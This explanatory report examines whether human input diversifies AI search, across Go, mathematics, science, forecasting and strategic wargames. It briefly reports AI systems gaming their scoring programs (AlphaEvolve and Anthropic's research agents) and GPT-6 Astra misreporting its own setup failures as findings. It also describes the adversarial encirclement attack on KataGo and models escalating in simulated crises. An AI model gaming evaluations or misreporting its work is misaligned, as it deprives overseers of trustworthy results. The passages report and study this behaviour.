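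The sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Its reciprocal, the number of equally popular patterns that would be just as concentrated, fell from about 200 to about 20.

The new patterns were better in that they left the two players more evenly placed. Players also spent less time on them during games and more on later moves that they could not prepare. Playing a narrower range of openings may therefore have been a good decision for each player, as taking ideas from AI often was for individual writers.

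The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. In the same team's study of move quality, less skilled players improved most. These results are compatible because weaker players had more mistakes to correct, while the strongest may have been better able to follow up the programs' opening moves.

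Players' games can become both more novel and more alike because the two studies measure different things. Suppose 100 players use 50 different patterns in a corner, then all switch to one that a program recommends. The sequence of moves on the whole board may still be new if they combine that pattern with different arrangements in the other corners or reach it in a different order. Those games would count as novel in Shin and colleagues' study but as identical in the study of corner patterns.

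The first two moves show a different trend. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Variety in the first two moves had been falling since the 1980s and reached its low point in 2012, before AlphaGo. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace returned to its earlier level within a few years.

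Variety can rise in the first two moves and fall in later moves. Beheim found some evidence of this in one of the main families of openings, where continuations multiplied in the internet era and became less varied after 2016. Beheim's longer record also suggests that AI is not the only cause of convergence. As professional Go grew, a few large communities of players replaced many small ones, and openings were less varied in the periods with the largest communities.

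In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the groups of stones and contested areas on a board affect one another, and combined these estimates into a single number called strategic tension (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of estimates). Tension is high when one move can affect several unsettled areas at once.

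In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled close to the level of a self-taught program. General improvement in players' skill doesn't explain the rise, because higher-ranked players' games have lower tension. Cerioli and colleagues link the early part of the rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but these programs were much weaker than professionals, so it is unclear why professionals would have adopted their style.

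The programs' style may also be harder for people to play. In games after 2016 that were still close, professionals made almost no large errors in the first 40 moves, but did so on 5% to 10% of moves in the middle of the game and almost 15% near the end. Cerioli and colleagues list complexity, tiredness and time pressure as possible causes. Random moves produce even more tension for most of the game, so high tension alone is not a sign of good play.

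Chess shows a similar narrowing. In *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), players with more experience of AI feedback used less varied openings as a group, and many appeared to specialise in the same directions.

### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo first learned to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions from their games, and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, report that after three days of training AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

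The two programs also differed in design, so the score does not isolate the effect of human data. Silver's team therefore trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Human games were unnecessary for superhuman play, and learning from them alone was worse than self-play. But the team did not train the human-data network further through self-play, so the comparison doesn't show whether mixing some human games into self-play would have helped.

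AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew. A member of the AlphaGo team recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that during training AlphaGo Zero found the corner patterns that people play, and then variations they had missed. Professionals now study those variations. Beheim similarly concludes that self-taught programs settled on the main families of openings that people had already developed.

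This agreement reflects well on human players, but it limits what their opening knowledge could add to a program's search. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. With a gap of nearly 1,300 points, a person would be expected to win less than one game in a thousand.

Self-taught programs can also begin with much more variety than people did, and still have more when training ends, at least on the first move in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* measures the variety of first moves in bits, which we can convert into an effective number of equally likely moves. AlphaZero began training with about 20, all the legal first moves, and narrowed them to about 7. Recorded human games widened from little more than one effective first move between 1400 and 1800 to between three and four at the end of the twentieth century.

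### Teaching KataGo what self-play misses

Self-play works less well in positions it rarely reaches. If the network that suggests KataGo's moves assigns a good move a very low probability, the search seldom tries it, and so produces few examples that could correct the network. Programs add random noise to their choices in training to reduce this problem, but noise is a poor way to find a long sequence in which every move must be right. Suppose a line needs five unusual moves and self-play finds each one 10% of the time. Only one attempt in 100,000 will complete the line, but if a person sets up the board after the fourth move, one in ten will.

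KataGo's developers have started some training games from positions that people supplied instead of from an empty board. KataGo plays both sides from there, and the network learns from the results. The developers have used this method for complicated corner sequences such as the Flying Dagger, which has so many branches that ordinary self-play covers them poorly. People supplying the positions need to know where the program needs practice, but they don't have to know the right answer.

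David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried this on a single problem in *Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World* (2019). The problem comes from a Japanese collection of 1713, and ordinary versions of KataGo misjudged it. After training on positions from the problem, KataGo could play it well enough to suggest changes to human analysts' solution.

The gain is easiest to see in the positions that people chose. Most games never reach those positions, so the effect on overall strength is probably much smaller. Similarly, training on human-made chess puzzles helped the smaller AlphaZero mainly with close variations of those puzzles.

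This method works only if someone notices the weakness first. The most serious known weakness in KataGo was discovered another way.

### The encirclement attack

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), describes how the program repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever led to wins. Its first successful method was to get KataGo to end the game early, when the attacker would win on a technicality of the scoring rules used in training.

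A later version of the attack won by capturing stones. The attacker makes a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, even when a few moves would save it, and loses a large number of stones at once. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo normally plays at a superhuman level.

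Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the method from the program's games. In early 2023, Pelrine used it without a computer's help to beat a bot running KataGo in 14 of 15 games.

An algorithm found the weakness that Pelrine exploited, so his wins are not good evidence that human creativity can find what self-play misses. Professionals had plenty of opportunity to find it themselves, since many practise against KataGo, as an interviewee tells Lantz in *go lives*. People chose the goal of the search, recognised a general method in the attacker's games and showed that a person could use it.

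The case still supports one argument for diversity. The attacker played ordinary Go badly but was useful because it had a different goal. KataGo's self-play rewards moves that beat a copy of itself, and a copy with the same blind spot rarely exploits it. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, though much less often, which suggests that adding a second self-taught program might not have removed the weakness.

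KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with encircled rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people constructed | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
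| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped the new ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on encirclement, so by 2024 the programs had learned to handle particular examples but not the danger of encirclement in general. Positions supplied by people had fixed only part of the weakness, and researchers again needed an automated search to find what remained.

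## Reports from AI-assisted science and mathematics

In much of science and mathematics, it takes years to find out whether a line of research was a good one. This makes it harder to tell whether a person improved the search than in chess, Go or optimisation, where every game has a result and every trial gets a score. The evidence comes mostly from publication records and accounts of individual discoveries, with only a few controlled tests.

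### A narrower range of topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

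Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their papers covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers measured this range by representing each paper as a point in an embedding space. They drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 others from the same field, found the centre of each set, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They did this 1,000 times for each field.

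| Measure | AI papers compared with other papers |
|---|---|
| Range of topics in samples of 1,000 papers | 4.63% smaller |
| Range of topics among the papers that cite a given paper | 3.46% larger |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less often |
| Inequality of citations (Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1) | 0.754, against 0.690 |

Ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, a 22% reduction would leave about seven. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws scientists to established problems with plenty of data, where many work in parallel without building on each other's results. They call this "collective hill-climbing" and warn that science could get stuck in local optima. Individuals gain while the group's variety falls, as with Go openings and AI-assisted metaphors.

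However, the 4.63% figure does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. It compares AI papers with other papers, and papers that share any method may look alike because their abstracts use the same vocabulary. Papers that used electron microscopes, for example, might also span a smaller range than the rest of their field. A fairer baseline would be papers that used another new method. AI papers are also less than 1% of the total, and adding them to the literature cannot reduce the range it covers. Science narrows only if the researchers who wrote them would otherwise have studied something more unusual, and publication records can't show whether they would have.

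The career advantages are also hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 10 papers a 7% chance. The researchers still found the advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the period they studied predates large language models.

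*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers that used AI scored higher on citations and on two measures of novelty, and that the benefits depended on how researchers used it. This result is compatible with that of Hao and colleagues, despite seeming opposite, because they measured diversity rather than novelty. If a hundred teams each applied a new kind of neural network to protein structures, every paper might be novel even though together they covered one small area of biology.

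### Using human habits to find what people miss

If many researchers study the same topics, a record of where they look can help a program search elsewhere. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built such a program to discover which materials have a given property and which drugs treat a given disease. They give an older example of an overlooked link. One group of researchers had connected Raynaud's disorder with thick blood, and another knew that fish oil thins blood. Few people read both literatures, so the link was missed until Swanson, an information scientist, suggested fish oil as a treatment.

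The program builds a network of papers, authors, materials and properties, then takes random walks through it. A walk might start at a property, jump to a random paper that mentions it, then to one of that paper's authors, then to a material in another paper by the same author. Researchers who study the property are likely to think of the materials that the walks reach often.

Sourati and Evans first used this to predict what people would discover. Using only papers published before 2001, the program listed 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties. By the end of 2018, scientists had confirmed about twice as many materials from its lists as from those of a program that used only the text of papers. Of the drugs it suggested for COVID-19, 38% entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only program. The trial figures measure how well each program predicted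 which drugs researchers would consider, not whether the drugs work.

They then reversed the program so that it favoured materials far from the relevant researchers. A coefficient, β, sets how much this distance counts towards a material's score, alongside its scientific plausibility. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the score is (1 − β) × plausibility + β × distance.

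| Material | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.90** | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Overlooked | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | **0.78** | 0.72 |
| Absurd | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 | **0.82** |

A little avoidance ranks the overlooked material first, but too much puts the absurd one there. Sourati and Evans found the same pattern in real data. As β, the degree of avoidance, rose above zero, the share of suggestions that scientists went on to publish fell sharply, but the suggestions' quality held up until β was about 0.4. The most reliable range was 0.2 to 0.3. For thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, suggestions made by avoiding people were better than those made by imitating them.

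The program ignores people at β = 0, which gives the study a baseline that most research on human input lacks. Human data was useful because it marked regions that people had already covered. But Sourati and Evans judged quality by theoretical calculations rather than experiments, and these calculations were available for about 45% of the properties. Researchers may also have avoided some materials for good reasons that the calculations leave out, such as cost or toxicity.

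### Expert hints to AlphaEvolve

For some problems in mathematics, a computer can score proposed solutions. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, maintains a population of computer programs. A language model writes altered versions of the better ones, a scoring program tests them, and the system keeps the best. Each program is usually a search method that gets a fixed time (for example, 100 seconds) to improve on the best solution so far. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

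Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They report that the system matched the best known result on most, beat it on several and fell short on others.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of a hint. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many grid points as possible. In a grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which mathematicians already knew. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out some fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known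 result. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1,030,000.

The hint did not describe how to build such a set. It was like telling the baker in the first section that some cake scores 9, without saying how much sugar it contains, so that the baker will not settle for a 6. But the researchers could give this hint only because people had already solved the problem. On an open problem, an expert could at best guess what is achievable, and a program could also set ambitious targets. Trying a series of targets chosen without expertise would show how much of the gain depends on human knowledge.

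Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert in the problem, and that insightful advice almost always helped. They are reporting their experience with the system, not a randomised comparison. They also got better at using AlphaEvolve with practice, which could account for some of the improvement.

The advice seems to have worked mainly by narrowing the search, because AlphaEvolve developed each suggestion as far as it could while keeping its main idea. The researchers also limited the system's input. When they wanted a formula that worked for problems of every size, they got better results by giving the system earlier solutions only for small cases.

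Cheaper language models sometimes added useful diversity. Runs that used only the strongest models could do worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one, possibly because the weaker model suggested different approaches. On one fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower. If the calls were of similar length, it cost 7% to 13% as much in total. The cheap model failed to find the most elaborate Nikodym sets, so this kind of variety has limits. Still, when a person's main contribution is variety, a model that costs a few dollars to run is an alternative.

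In one case, AlphaEvolve proposed a three-dimensional Nikodym set built from surfaces so complicated that another AI system, Deep Think, struggled to analyse them. Mathematicians then replaced these with simpler surfaces, added an argument based on random choices, and beat the best known construction. Neither AlphaEvolve nor the mathematicians appear to have reached this result alone, although the team does not say how far AlphaEvolve would have got with more computing.

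People also wrote the scoring programs. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in them instead of solving the problem, and a score that rewarded small improvements could guide it better than one that counted only complete successes. A badly chosen score can therefore misdirect even a very diverse search.

### Elliptic curves and a technique from 2006

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves of higher rank. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024.

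In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Anthropic's model Claude took only days to beat the record. Three curves of rank at least 32 have since been found. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves come from Elkies's technique of slicing a particular surface in the right way.

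Elkies narrowed the search, much as the engineer narrowed the range of etching recipes. The surface marks out a region where high-rank curves are more common than usual, though still very rare. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the search, estimates that he and others have checked about 10 billion billion curves. Li has also found several other surfaces that work about as well, so searchers now have more than one good region to explore.

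Quanta Magazine notes that Elkies was not trying to break rank records when he developed the technique. A search aimed only at the highest rank might not have found it. But the technique is 20 years old, and any program can now use it. The records show that an old human idea can be very valuable to AI, but they don't show that the AI search needed a person with new ideas in 2026, or how much of the progress came from AI and how much from checking so many curves.

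### Results that needed less human help

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes results with varying amounts of human input, from collaborations such as Donald Knuth's use of Claude Opus 4.6 on a problem about routes through networks to several papers that DeepMind's system Aletheia produced with minimal human intervention.

An AI system that writes a paper almost alone may still depend on people to choose the problem and decide which results are worth publishing. Those choices direct the search but add no new methods to it.

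It can also be hard to tell how much an AI result depends on earlier human work. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports on a controversy about OpenAI and the twin prime conjecture, in which AI tried to break a record set by a person. An earlier human result may show an AI which methods are worth trying. To know whether the AI depended on that result, we would need to repeat the search with a model that had never seen it.

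### What success stories leave out

Most accounts of discoveries describe a single search, so there is nothing to compare it with. If a mathematician makes a suggestion and the AI then finds a proof, readers can't tell whether the AI would have found it without the suggestion. The Nikodym experiment is more informative because the researchers ran the search both with and without the hint.

Successes also get more attention than failures. Suppose 200 mathematicians each give an AI a hint on a different open problem, and it solves 5% of the problems with or without a hint. Ten solutions will appear, each with a description of the hint. If nobody writes about the other 190 hints, these ten hints will look much more useful than they were. The bias can go the other way too, because companies that sell AI have reason to publicise the results that needed the least human help.

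One remedy is to choose the problems in advance and report every result. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes a test of ten research-level problems, of which the best model got six or seven right in June 2026. A similar test of human input would randomly assign half of the problems to an AI alone and half to an AI working with a mathematician.

Training data makes it harder to tell whose idea something was. AlphaEvolve found a four-dimensional construction that was very close to one in the literature, although the researchers had not given it the relevant paper. The language model could have reached the construction independently or learned it in training.

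Someone deciding whether to add a person to a search today can treat the training data as part of the AI, since the AI has it either way. But the source of that data matters a great deal if we want to know whether AI could keep producing new approaches without people, because much of its present variety may come from ideas that people published.

### Trials of research ideas

A better test is to take ideas from people and from models, carry them out, and compare the results. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did the first part of this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, with more than 100 language technology researchers. Some wrote ideas, and others judged these and a language model's ideas without knowing the source of each. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The model's ideas were also repetitive. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto removed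 near-duplicates from 4,000 ideas it had generated on a topic, only about 200 remained.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

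This result is a reason for caution about experiments that stop at the idea stage, including those that use novelty ratings as evidence of useful diversity. An idea can seem original partly because nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work. But the trial was small and used a model from 2024. It also compared human ideas with AI ideas, so it did not test whether people and models would do better by developing ideas together.

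More recent models still have some of the same difficulties. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met 65% of the standards expected of an employee. These models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

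Newer models still fall short. None of the six models tested in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the employee standard. If the October pattern still holds, a person working with such a model might help more by checking its experiments than by suggesting more directions.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could find an idea that was not in their training data. They chose an AI training technique that people had recently invented and the tested models had never seen. Agents then tried to match its performance gain with an innovation of their own. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

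This deals with the training-data problem, but the comparison favours people because Owen and Bye chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Many researchers trying to invent such a technique would presumably have achieved less than 15% of its improvement. A fairer baseline would give several human teams the same starting point and budget as the agents.

Models do better when they can measure their progress. Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using guidance from a weaker one. The agents succeeded with some approaches the researchers had expected to fail, so following the experts' advice might have excluded good options. But the agents also exploited the scoring system in ways nobody had anticipated. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good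 evaluations.

In the randomised trial reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This shows how much a better model helps a person, but measuring how much the person adds would require the trial to include Fable 5 working alone, with extra computing equal in cost to eight hours of a researcher's time.

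## Keeping people in strategic decisions

Suppose a government uses AI to plan its response to a naval crisis. It might keep people in the decision for four reasons. An officer might suggest an option that the AI left out. Someone might notice that the AI's plan relies on an outdated map. A minister might know that the government cares more about keeping an ally than about winning the dispute. And if the plan goes wrong, voters and courts will want someone to answer for it.

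Only the first of these reasons requires people to widen the search. Someone who notices the old map can catch the AI's mistake without adding a new option. The minister tells the AI what to search for, and can be answerable for a plan without having improved it. Error checking, knowledge of aims and responsibility would therefore still be reasons to keep people involved even if human input did not diversify search at all. But the case for error checking needs evidence that people do it well, because someone is a poor checker if most of the plans they overrule are good.

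### Pooled experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the average synergy (the team's gain over its better member) in standard deviations.

| Experiments | Average synergy |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 |
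| Creation tasks (producing something open-ended) | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when working alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when working alone | −0.54 |

The creation result comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but its difference from the decision result is statistically significant. Strategy involves both creating options and deciding between them. The difference suggests that people may contribute more to creating the options, although few of the pooled tasks closely resembled strategy.

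One set of experiments, which used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time, shows why the stronger partner matters. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, worse than the AI alone. When classifying bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The selector formula predicts the same pattern even for people who are equally discerning at both tasks.

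In their 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, a result they call exploratory. Their 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments had fixed the division in advance.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made different errors that partly cancelled out. This is good evidence that human input adds useful diversity in diagnosis, where each case has a correct answer, but strategists often have no such answer to check against, even years later.

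### Predicting which ventures will succeed

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested a more strategic kind of judgement by asking people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the answers. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers combined the judgements of 346 managers into one ranking, and three investors with MBAs each ranked all 30 projects.

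| Ranking | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |

In a prediction tournament on technology ventures, Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, and the best investor put 67% in the right order. Adding the investor's predictions to Gemini's lowered the correlation. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), the University of Michigan's report on the study, calls this effect the "augmentation trap". Adding a second model raised the correlation slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant.

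The combined ranking weighted Gemini and the investor equally, which is usually a mistake when one partner is weaker, but a better weighting would hardly have helped here. The three correlations imply that the two rankings correlated with each other at about 0.58. At that level, the best weight for the investor is roughly 5%, and the combined correlation stays at 0.74. The investor often disagreed with Gemini, but the disagreements added almost no information about which projects would succeed.

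With only 30 projects, these figures are uncertain, and even the gap between Gemini and the best investor is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Correlation also gives little weight to finding the few big winners. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The tests of combined rankings used correlation, so they don't show whether the managers could have helped Gemini find winners.

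Csaszar and colleagues also did not let people and models discuss the projects. Everyone ranked the same 30 projects, so the study tests how well they judge existing options, and a person who ranks ventures badly might still think of a good one.

### Adding people to strong forecasts

Forecasting tournaments can test human contributions over many more questions. They usually report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

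In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) combined their AI system's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where traders bet on events. They chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score and tested each combination on questions they hadn't used to choose the weights.

| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from the benchmark ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
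| 1,610 harder questions | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

On the first set, where the AI was stronger than the market, adding the market's human forecasts did not help. On the second set, where the market was stronger, combining the two beat either alone, and the best mix gave the AI a weight of about one third.

Adding a weaker AI to a forecast does not always improve it. In *ForecastGym* (2026), four models averaged together scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176, where lower is better. Giving the market 80% of the weight produced 0.179, much better than the models alone but slightly worse than the market alone. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) likewise found that the average of a group of models had about twice the market's Brier score. It attributes the gap partly to traders reacting to news and to one another, which the models could not do.

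Market prices are an imperfect measure of human judgement, since traders can use AI. The best individual forecasters are a cleaner comparison, but people disagree about whether AI has caught up with them. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute acknowledges this limitation. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat teams of bots in all four quarterly comparisons, but the last of these was in the second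 quarter of 2025.

If AI does pull ahead, people could still help by making different errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about weaker forecasters in general. Another AI model could help in the same way. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models made highly correlated predictions, and that Grok 4 was especially useful in a group because its predictions were less like the others'. A fair test of human forecasters would therefore compare adding a person to a group of models with adding a model like Grok 4.

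In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people trade alongside algorithms in markets on whether 30 scientific findings would hold up when repeated. The mixed markets matched or beat the algorithm-only ones in four of six fields, all but marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so one surprising result could change which kind of market did better there.

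### Wargames without a right answer

Military planners use wargames to rehearse crisis decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and the models played separately, simulating the discussion within each team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

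The models were a poor substitute for a varied team. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. Stating the president's aims did not reliably help either. The aims included avoiding escalation, yet listing them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

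These results show that models and experts choose differently, but not which chooses better, because the designers built the game to have no best action. The models are also old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation with a similar problem, in which models tended to escalate over 14 simulated days, sometimes suddenly.

Newer models do not clearly behave differently. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure.

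If models never choose concessions, a person who proposes one adds a potentially important option to the search. This is the best argument for human diversity in the wargame studies, but it is untested. The models played one another, so we don't know how often people would have conceded or whether conceding would have ended the crisis on better terms. Telling the models to consider at least one concession would be easier than involving a person, so an experiment should test both.

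AI can also diversify human planning. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody can list the things that would not occur to them. They hope that AI agents with their own goals will come up with moves that officers miss after decades of similar training.

### How strategy differs from chess

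Centaurs lost their advantage in chess as engines improved, but strategy differs from chess in ways that could delay or prevent the same outcome.

A country may face a particular kind of crisis only once in a generation, so AI loses the advantage it has in chess, where it can practise on millions of games. The rarity of these crises also makes it hard to find out which people deserve a say. Showing that one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%, at the usual statistical standards, would take about 350 decisions from each. The three investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and nobody could have known beforehand which of them to consult.

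When feedback is slow, each trial takes a long time, and in theory this is when human starting points are most valuable. But a bad idea can also stay in use for years, whereas a bad guess in the word game disappeared within one round. Evidence from business is mixed. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large field experiment in forecasting retail demand, where automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, and human adjustments helped over long periods in stable markets. Strategic decisions often involve both long periods and high uncertainty, so it is unclear which result applies.

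The case for involving people is stronger when goals are disputed. In another study that Chakravorti and colleagues describe, AI support made a bakery's sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Whether that was an improvement depends on what the owner wanted. A person has to decide that, because better forecasts cannot settle which goal matters more. However, a person who clarifies the goals may not add any new options.

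Being predictable is a disadvantage against opponents who adapt. Suppose a commander must send supplies by one of two routes, and the commander's AI recommends the northern one 90% of the time. If the commander follows the advice, an enemy with the same AI can block that route and be right 90% of the time. A commander who ignores the advice and is hard to predict does better, but so does one who tosses a coin, which reduces the enemy's success to 50%. Variety is useful here, but it doesn't have to come from a person.

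Opponents may also act differently depending on whether a human or an AI is making the decisions. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, until the partners learned they were playing a bot. A government might therefore want a human negotiator even if an AI would choose better offers.

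### Seeing the AI's answer first

People can add independent information only if they form a view before they see the AI's. Otherwise they tend to move towards the AI's answer and repeat its errors. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and others showing that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

For example, suppose 25 people each estimate the length of a war. Their errors are independent, typically 4 months, and as likely to be too high as too low. An AI's typical error is 2 months.

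| | Typical individual error | Typical error of the 25-person average |
|---|---|---|
| People estimate alone | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| People see the AI's estimate and move halfway to it | 2.2 | 1.1 |

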